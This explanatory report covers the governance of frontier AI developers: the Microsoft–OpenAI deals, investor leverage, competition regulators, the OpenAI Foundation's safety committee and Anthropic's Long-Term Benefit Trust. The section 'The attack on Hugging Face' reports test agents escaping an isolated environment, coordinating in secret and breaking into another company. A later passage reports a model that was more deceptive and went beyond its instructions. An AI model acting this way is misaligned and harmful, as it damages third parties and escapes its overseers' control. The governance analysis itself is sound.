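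Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, but it did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's board could therefore, in principle, keep its most powerful models from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring them AGI. This protected the nonprofit's mission from commercial pressure, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to make the declaration early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

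Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated twice. Microsoft announced the first set of terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and the second in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | No longer matters for the licence or payments |
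| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, without AGI | Runs to 2032 and includes models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Yes | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total limit |
| Computing | Microsoft has first refusal on most new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion | OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, usually Microsoft's first |

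Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, the two companies said jointly that nothing in their October terms had changed. They revised those terms in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, they did so because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. By the end of July, Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times.

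The AGI clause restrained Microsoft, not OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI gave it up in exchange for freedom to work with other companies. The October terms required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but the announcement did not define those guardrails.

### Investors who set a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. The CMA's decision confirms that they received convertible interests instead of ordinary shares. Press reports at the time said the investment would convert to debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

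OpenAI had heavy losses and revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024, so the condition could have left it with a debt of nearly twice its yearly sales. SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

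The deadlines also strengthened Microsoft's position. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its existing rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA redacted the details from its published decision, but it called the right an ordinary financial protection and thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Such a veto becomes more valuable as a deadline approaches, because each month of delay does the company more harm. In the final deal, Microsoft obtained a longer licence and a large computing order but gave up its right of first refusal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the veto was worth.

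None of these investors needed a board seat to push for the restructuring. Altman wanted it too, so they were not using their power to restrain him. This is the clearest example of investors changing how a frontier AI developer is organised, and it removed a limit on investors' profits that was meant to protect OpenAI's mission.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by January 2025 and Google had invested $2.55 billion, according to public reports collected by FTC staff. Both reportedly held non-voting shares. Anthropic in turn had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's.

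Amazon put much of its money into Anthropic through convertible notes, loans that can become shares. A lender has no vote on directors, but it ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails and can convert its notes to share in the gains if the company succeeds. Before Anthropic's listing, Amazon agreed to exchange some of its notes for shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing projected those stakes for after the listing. Both would be mostly Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. Amazon kept billions of dollars of notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian trade-press account of TechCrunch's reporting.

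Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon accepted a 12% cap on its stake. That is below the projected 14.7%, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months because of a safety concern and missed a revenue target as a result, it could lose funding even if Google never objected to the delay or knew the reason for it. A condition like this gives a company's leaders a strong incentive to keep growing without giving the investor any say over how they do it.

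Suppliers have become lenders too. Broadcom finances the rent on Anthropic's chips through $42 billion of notes, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the rate is annual, $42 billion of debt would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Lenders on these terms have no say while a company is healthy, but they can gain a great deal of influence if it cannot repay them.

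### How regulators treated influence without ownership

British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and enough votes to outvote everyone else. The Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal only if the investor moves up a level.

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after events that it later judged Microsoft had influenced but not driven. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI first denied this, but in September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position.

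The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through the computing it supplied, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a joint project with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the project did not go ahead. But OpenAI found new investors and computing suppliers against Microsoft's interests, and it decided for itself which models to build. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

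The timing helped Microsoft. The CMA had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain then. By 2023 it was too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, so the CMA could act only if that influence had since become control. An investor can therefore gain influence over a small laboratory without a review and keep it as the laboratory becomes one of the world's most important companies.

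The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. That year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the size tests for a review. None of these decisions found the partnerships harmless to competition.

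The FTC's staff studied all three partnerships and made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. They found that the cloud companies' rights to be consulted varied, but at least one developer had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue. At least one developer effectively could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

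The report also describes "circular spending", in which a developer commits to spend much of an investment on the investor's own services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $4 billion of orders in return. If the computing costs $2.5 billion to supply, the company has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a stake that would cost a pension fund $4 billion. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could still use or resell the equipment. An investor this well protected has less reason to supervise the developer's leadership closely.

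The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the report. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in". Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by another commissioner, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

### Founders with special votes at private companies

Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025, before it had released a product, the company announced that it had raised about $2 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. The company has not published its voting terms, but press reports, chiefly in The Information, have described them.

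According to those reports, Murati has one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would cast five votes and the others four. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and the holders let her vote on their behalf. If so, by the formula for unequal votes, founding shares would carry a majority once they exceeded 1/101 of the company, or just under 1%.

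Delaware law permits both arrangements because a charter can give one director more votes than another. The board vote gives more control than any arrangement at Meta, where the directors can at least outvote Zuckerberg at a meeting.

Less is known about Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company said at its launch that its business model would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure, but it did not describe the votes attached to its shares. It was reportedly valued at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy the company and that Sutskever turned it down. He may have had enough votes to refuse alone, or his investors may have agreed that the company would be worth more later, so the refusal does not establish that he has special voting rights.

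Even secure voting control does not stop a founder's staff from leaving, and no corporate charter can. Two of Murati's co-founders left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026. This was a milder version of the problem OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, when employees threatened to quit.

### Why investors defer

Investors accept some of these terms because they see promise in AI. An investor who asks for a board seat or objects to 100-vote shares can lose the deal to one who does not. In 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked its new investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. A company can usually make such a demand only when it has enough willing investors.

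Investors who already hold shares also have a reason to defer to founders, because a reputation for fighting them can make it harder to join later deals. Suppose a fund could save $10 million on its stake by fighting a founder's decision, but doing so would lower its chance of joining a later deal by five percentage points. If that deal would earn the fund $500 million, the fight would cost it $25 million in expected profit. The fund would do better financially by staying quiet, even if it were sure the founder was wrong. Investor deference can therefore be rational for every investor in a company, even when its leadership badly needs a challenge.

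Competition law discourages large technology companies in particular from taking board seats. US law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build AI models themselves. Merger authorities also consider board rights when they assess control. The CMA counted the loss of Microsoft's observer seat among the signs that its influence had limits. An investor that wants to avoid a merger review therefore has a reason to give up board rights that would help it supervise its investment. Delaware law adds another reason, since an investor who can choose most of a board may owe duties to the other shareholders.

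The cloud companies' sales to the AI developers they invest in matter at least as much. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Sostav. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, Amazon's projected stake would be worth about $206 billion. Both figures depend on Anthropic continuing to grow, so Amazon's interests as a shareholder do little to counter its interests as a supplier.

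Some of these companies have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon owns shares in both, and according to Sostav, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the listing. In theory, an investor in both might want them to race less, because it gains little when one takes customers from the other. But competition law would make it risky to act on that preference, and Amazon and Microsoft also profit from selling the computing power that a race requires.

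### Is a supplier stronger than a director?

One director on a board of nine can ask questions and vote, but needs four others to stop anything. A supplier that provides most of a developer's computing can delay a product by delivering capacity late, without needing support on the board or a legal argument. On the CMA's evidence, Microsoft influenced OpenAI's business far more through computing and licences than it could have through the board seat it never filled.

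The power of an investor that also supplies cloud computing depends on how easily the developer can switch providers. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It loosened that exclusivity in January 2025, gave up its right of first refusal that October and let OpenAI sell its products on any cloud in April 2026. Having several suppliers limits the pressure any one of them can put on the board, but also on the chief executive.

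A supplier that threatens to cut off a developer must also be willing to accept losses itself. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) relays an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traces about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own stake. It can therefore threaten small delays much more credibly than a complete stop. Contracts also limit such threats, because a supplier that withholds promised computing can face a claim for damages.

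Whose interests investors' pressure serves matters more than how strong it is. The disputes described in the CMA's decision were about which cloud OpenAI used, whom it worked with and how it sold its models. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to care about these issues, but no duty to put OpenAI's mission or the public first. Directors of a public benefit corporation do have a duty to weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects, though hardly anyone can enforce it.

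Suppose a developer's leaders want to release a model that its safety team considers dangerous. The cloud supplier earns money from every customer who uses the model, so it has a financial reason to support the release. It might still object if it feared being blamed for an accident, or if the model threatened its own systems, and then its leverage could be very useful. A director could be the only person with both access to the safety team's findings and a duty to consider them, but would need a majority of the board to stop the release.

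## OpenAI since 2023: a foundation that controls the company on paper

The nonprofit kept its legal powers when directors gave up their seats in November 2023. The new board, led by Bret Taylor, could still dismiss Altman and still owed its loyalty to the mission, not to investors. Thirteen months later, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up most of those powers.

Under the plan of December 2024, the for-profit subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business itself. The nonprofit would have held a minority stake and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder. State attorneys general, who supervise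 the nonprofit as a charity, would have lost nearly all their oversight of OpenAI's business.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization, because it is a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal.

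OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, when Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would keep control and that the board had decided this after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general (OpenAI (2025)). Altman told staff that the limits on investors' returns would still be removed. He argued that the limits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not with many companies competing to build it. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future nonprofit board could "in theory" fire the leadership again.

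The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows how much the new structure differs from both the old one and the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
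| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above investors' limits | A reported $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. But a delay of a few months would make little difference over fifteen years. The Foundation's 26% stake creates a more immediate conflict, because at the October 2025 valuation every 1% change in Group's value was worth $1.3 billion to the Foundation.

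### What the Foundation controls

OpenAI set out its commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and accepted nearly identical terms from Delaware. The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which carry decisive rights, unlike Anthropic's shares of the same name. While the Foundation holds them, only its board can appoint Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation, a charity, also has vetoes that resemble an investor's protective provisions. Group cannot change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors without the Foundation's written approval.

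Other shareholders can remove Group's directors too, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter. They need two-thirds of the votes and can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, they need about 90% of the remaining votes, or 83% if new share issues reduce its stake to 20%. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors have little prospect of taking over the board.

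The Foundation therefore chooses the whole board while holding about a quarter of the equity, and its own directors still choose their successors. Not For Private Gain warns that if those directors are mainly loyal to the company, Class N shares will protect them from large investors rather than the public from the company. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

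### Safety without shareholders

Group's charter is stricter than the law for an ordinary PBC. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month but could help attackers shut down hospitals. Group's directors would have to ignore the earnings, which directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh against the danger.

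The charter rule still leaves directors considerable discretion. OpenAI has not published which decisions it treats as safety and security matters. A vote on releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but a lobbying campaign or a schedule that shortens testing might not. Directors can also argue for speed without mentioning profit. In his May 2025 letter, Altman called people's use of ChatGPT for science and health one of the most direct ways to fulfil the mission, and wrote that making AI widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars. A director who agrees can sincerely support an early release, or a decision that helps raise money, as a benefit to humanity.

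*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Critics see the change as a sign of the company's priorities, but its legal effect is probably small. The memorandum relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the rule about safety decisions applies regardless of the mission statement's wording.

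The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. A contract must give it an effective right to approve Group's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions or halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to prove that management broke a rule. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Foundation can change the committee's authority but must notify California's attorney general before any material change.

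The committee's chair cannot sit on Group's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The current chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members may sit on both boards.

### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

Members of the public cannot enforce these commitments, but the attorneys general can act for them. If the Foundation's directors kept a Group director who was undermining the mission, or let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue them for breach of duty. An ordinary PBC has no comparable official supervising how it treats the public.

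California can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. The state's officials can meet senior Group executives every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. The Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. They can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study such a proposal.

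The notice period for structural changes gives California time to go to court, but no veto. The memorandum sets no fines and does not require OpenAI to tell the state before it releases a model, so officials may learn of a dangerous decision only after the company has carried it out. They would then have to persuade a judge that directors had failed in their duty, rather than made a difficult judgement that turned out badly.

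### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

All nine members of Group's board also sit on the Foundation's board. They are Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. D'Angelo is the only one left of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

| 2026 | Foundation directors | Also on Group's board | Foundation only |
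|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| After Vélez and Vince joined in July | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| After Paul Christiano joined on 9 September | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". A reasonable argument for it is that directors who attend Group's meetings know more about the business than a separate board that depends on executives' summaries. Poor information was one of the old board's main complaints about Altman.

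But the overlap means the nine are supervising themselves. Suppose they all approve a release at a Group meeting, and the Foundation's board then meets. If the board decides by ordinary majority, Kolter and Christiano would need to win over four of the nine to reverse the decision. The committee could use its separate power to halt the release, but only if enough of its members were willing to overrule a decision that some of them might have made.

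The agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. OpenAI had written that an existing director would leave Group's board, but it appointed Christiano from outside. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, accepts that this met the requirement but suggests that the appointment was partly public relations, since it came during an uproar over safety. Even if it was, a board that wanted only a quiet supporter would have been unlikely to choose Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher known for taking catastrophic risks seriously.

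### Could these directors dismiss Altman?

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, of bylaws that OpenAI adopted during the restructuring. Dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, whereas in 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Altman is the only employee among Group's nine directors, so six of the other eight must vote against him, and three can block his dismissal.

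The Foundation offers a way around those three. If five of the eight wanted Altman to leave, their vote at Group would fail, but with Kolter and Christiano they would have seven of the Foundation's eleven votes. They could then remove the three who supported him from Group's board and vote again. This would give Altman time to rally staff and investors, as he did in 2023.

The directors may also have little wish to try. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thought the new board was pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

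Most of Group's directors must be independent, but Group's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only executive on the board, so the company can easily meet the requirement under a narrow definition of independence. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists several connections that might affect directors' judgement. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. D'Angelo and Altman own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

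Altman has the largest known conflicts of interest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. They include about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. A high price could make Altman richer at OpenAI's expense. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation into his business dealings.

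### The first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain checked twenty commitments in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. Its results show how little outsiders can see.

| Critics' assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Not yet due | 2 |

The critics could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. They presumed compliance with eight more because they had no evidence of a violation, though in several cases they also had little evidence of compliance. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether dual directors have completed their required training or what OpenAI tells California in their regular meetings. The critics doubted compliance with three commitments, which concern the rule on safety decisions, the support that Group gives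 the Foundation, and the independence of most directors.

The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mainly for grants and operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Yet Group must provide, free of charge, any staff and technology the Foundation reasonably requests for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could probably get more help if the Foundation's directors insisted on it.

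Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Group "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. Taylor may only have meant that Group employs the researchers, but those researchers cannot independently oversee their own employer.

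OpenAI says its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was surely a failed attempt to do so.

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is better evidence against Weissman's view. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance. These delays are the best evidence that the committee does more than approve management's decisions. But OpenAI has not published the reasons for them or their length, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented anything dangerous or only asked for a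 few more days of testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May a team noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its tests of hacking ability three days later.

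Group's directors had to put the mission first on decisions like these, and the committee had authority over safety in development as well as release. But the committee could only stop tests it knew about, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether Kolter or his colleagues knew of the earlier warnings. Reviewing each finished model before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they carried it out.

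OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. California's attorney general opened his own inquiry, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attorney general and the commission can compel OpenAI to produce evidence without any board member's support.

### Who stopped the models?

OpenAI restrained itself several times in the following weeks. In early August, after preliminary tests of the unreleased Astra, it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities* attributes this conclusion to executives. Under OpenAI's rules, "Critical" ability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company suspended internal work on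 Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. On 18 August it announced further steps to slow training while it improved its safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run ten days later.

In late September OpenAI abandoned the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised security concerns. In Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Jain said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

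These accounts attribute the decisions to executives, researchers or the company as a whole, not to the committee or the Foundation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to OpenAI. Management therefore seems to have stopped the models itself. The committee may have advised management or acted in private, since the two earlier delays became public only because Kolter testified. Its veto may also have had an effect without being used, if executives abandoned a model because they expected the committee to reject it.

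Management deserves credit for its caution, but that caution does not show what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a model that management wanted to release. A formal delay that management does not resist is only a mild test of the committee's power. A harder test would be an order to withhold a profitable model for a year while a competitor released something similar.

OpenAI's handling of its own rules gives some reason for doubt. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the conditions for releasing models, left safeguards for Critical models to an update due before any model reached that level. *Not For Private Gain* reports that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical before making the update. The committee could have insisted that the update come first, but there is no public sign that it did.

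Jackson praised the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that a private company should not make it. The Foundation was meant to address part of that objection by giving a charity with a public mission the final say. So far, the only public evidence that it has used that power is Kolter's brief account of two delays.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI to enforce its charitable mission, while Musk tried to enforce it through a private lawsuit. OpenAI's memorandum with California left other litigation unaffected, so it did not settle his claims. The judge dismissed them after the trial, and the 2025 structure stayed in place.

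Musk controls a competing AI developer, so he had a commercial reason to sue as well as a complaint about OpenAI's mission. Even so, his lawsuit revealed more about OpenAI's governance than the company had volunteered, including the two-thirds rule for dismissing Altman, Kolter's account of the delays and details of directors' financial interests.

OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's contract would survive. Both could survive a listing. Group could sell shares to the public while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and investors would own most of the company but could not choose its board. The company would probably count as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules, but its agreements with the attorneys general would still require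 a majority of independent directors.

Investors might pay more for shares in Group if the Foundation could not block the company's product releases. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 5% rise in Group's value would add about $10 billion to it. The memorandum leaves any decision to give up the Class N shares to the Foundation's board. Its directors could argue that the extra money would pay for more charitable work, although nine of the eleven would also be directors of Group, which would gain independence from the Foundation. The attorneys general would have to decide quickly whether to challenge them in court.

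## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors and founders who hold the votes

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It divides the powers that OpenAI's Foundation holds between an outside trust, which chooses most of the directors, and seven founders, who decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing. It published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

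That was three years and two days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) marked the anniversary in *As Anthropic Goes Public* by asking who at Anthropic can say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission.

### How the Trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial interest in the company a say over its board. Under the original terms, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trustees held special Class T shares. These let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money. The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain important actions by the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about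 the company's charter, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as OpenAI's nonprofit directors do. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise, but no trustee sits on Anthropic's board, so a trustee who thinks its directors have neglected safety does not have to admit to having voted with them. But trustees also see less of the business, and probably depend on directors and executives to tell them about it.

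Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

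None of the four is an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of Anthropic's first trustees but left in 2024. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, wrote that the trustees seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. He added that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so they may not need to be technical experts, but they do need to know enough to notice when directors have accepted a bad answer from management.

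### A majority that lasted 38 days

The Trust was slow to use its powers. Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, became its first publicly announced appointee to Anthropic's board in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. On 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic said for the first time that the Trust's appointees were a majority. Kreps resigned on 22 May.

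His seat was still empty on 7 October. According to loops, that left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a 3–3 split over whether to release a model. The Trust had the right to a majority, which the trustees could have secured at any time by filling the seat.

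Outsiders could not be sure which directors the Trust had chosen. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February 2026. Because nobody else had a seat to fill, loops reasoned that the Trust must have appointed him. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee, which would mean the Trust's majority included a founder.

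### Could shareholders override the Trust?

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. Critics replied that the Trust might be powerless in practice. Trustees who expect investors to take away their powers will avoid provoking them, so the threat can restrain them even if nobody calls a vote. Anthropic responded that the Trust was an experiment and that the company needed a way to correct mistakes in its design. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power.

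*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds from an earlier version of the charter, which set two alternatives. The first required a set proportion of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A preferred shares and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred shares. The second required 85% of all general votes, excluding the Trust's. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares counted towards neither.

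The 85% route gave the Trust strong protection, because holders of just over 15% of the votes could block a change. The other route was easier, because founders and investors could use it together even if every employee with ordinary shares objected. An amendment also needed approval from 75% of the directors, so once the Trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of its appointees would have had to agree.

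Anthropic later changed those terms. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. But the power to dissolve the Trust could be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to appoint particular directors. In the post, loops urged Anthropic to release both agreements.

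The listing brought yet another charter. The blogger Zvi read the October prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' role depends on a type of share that no other company in this comparison has.

### Five classes of shares

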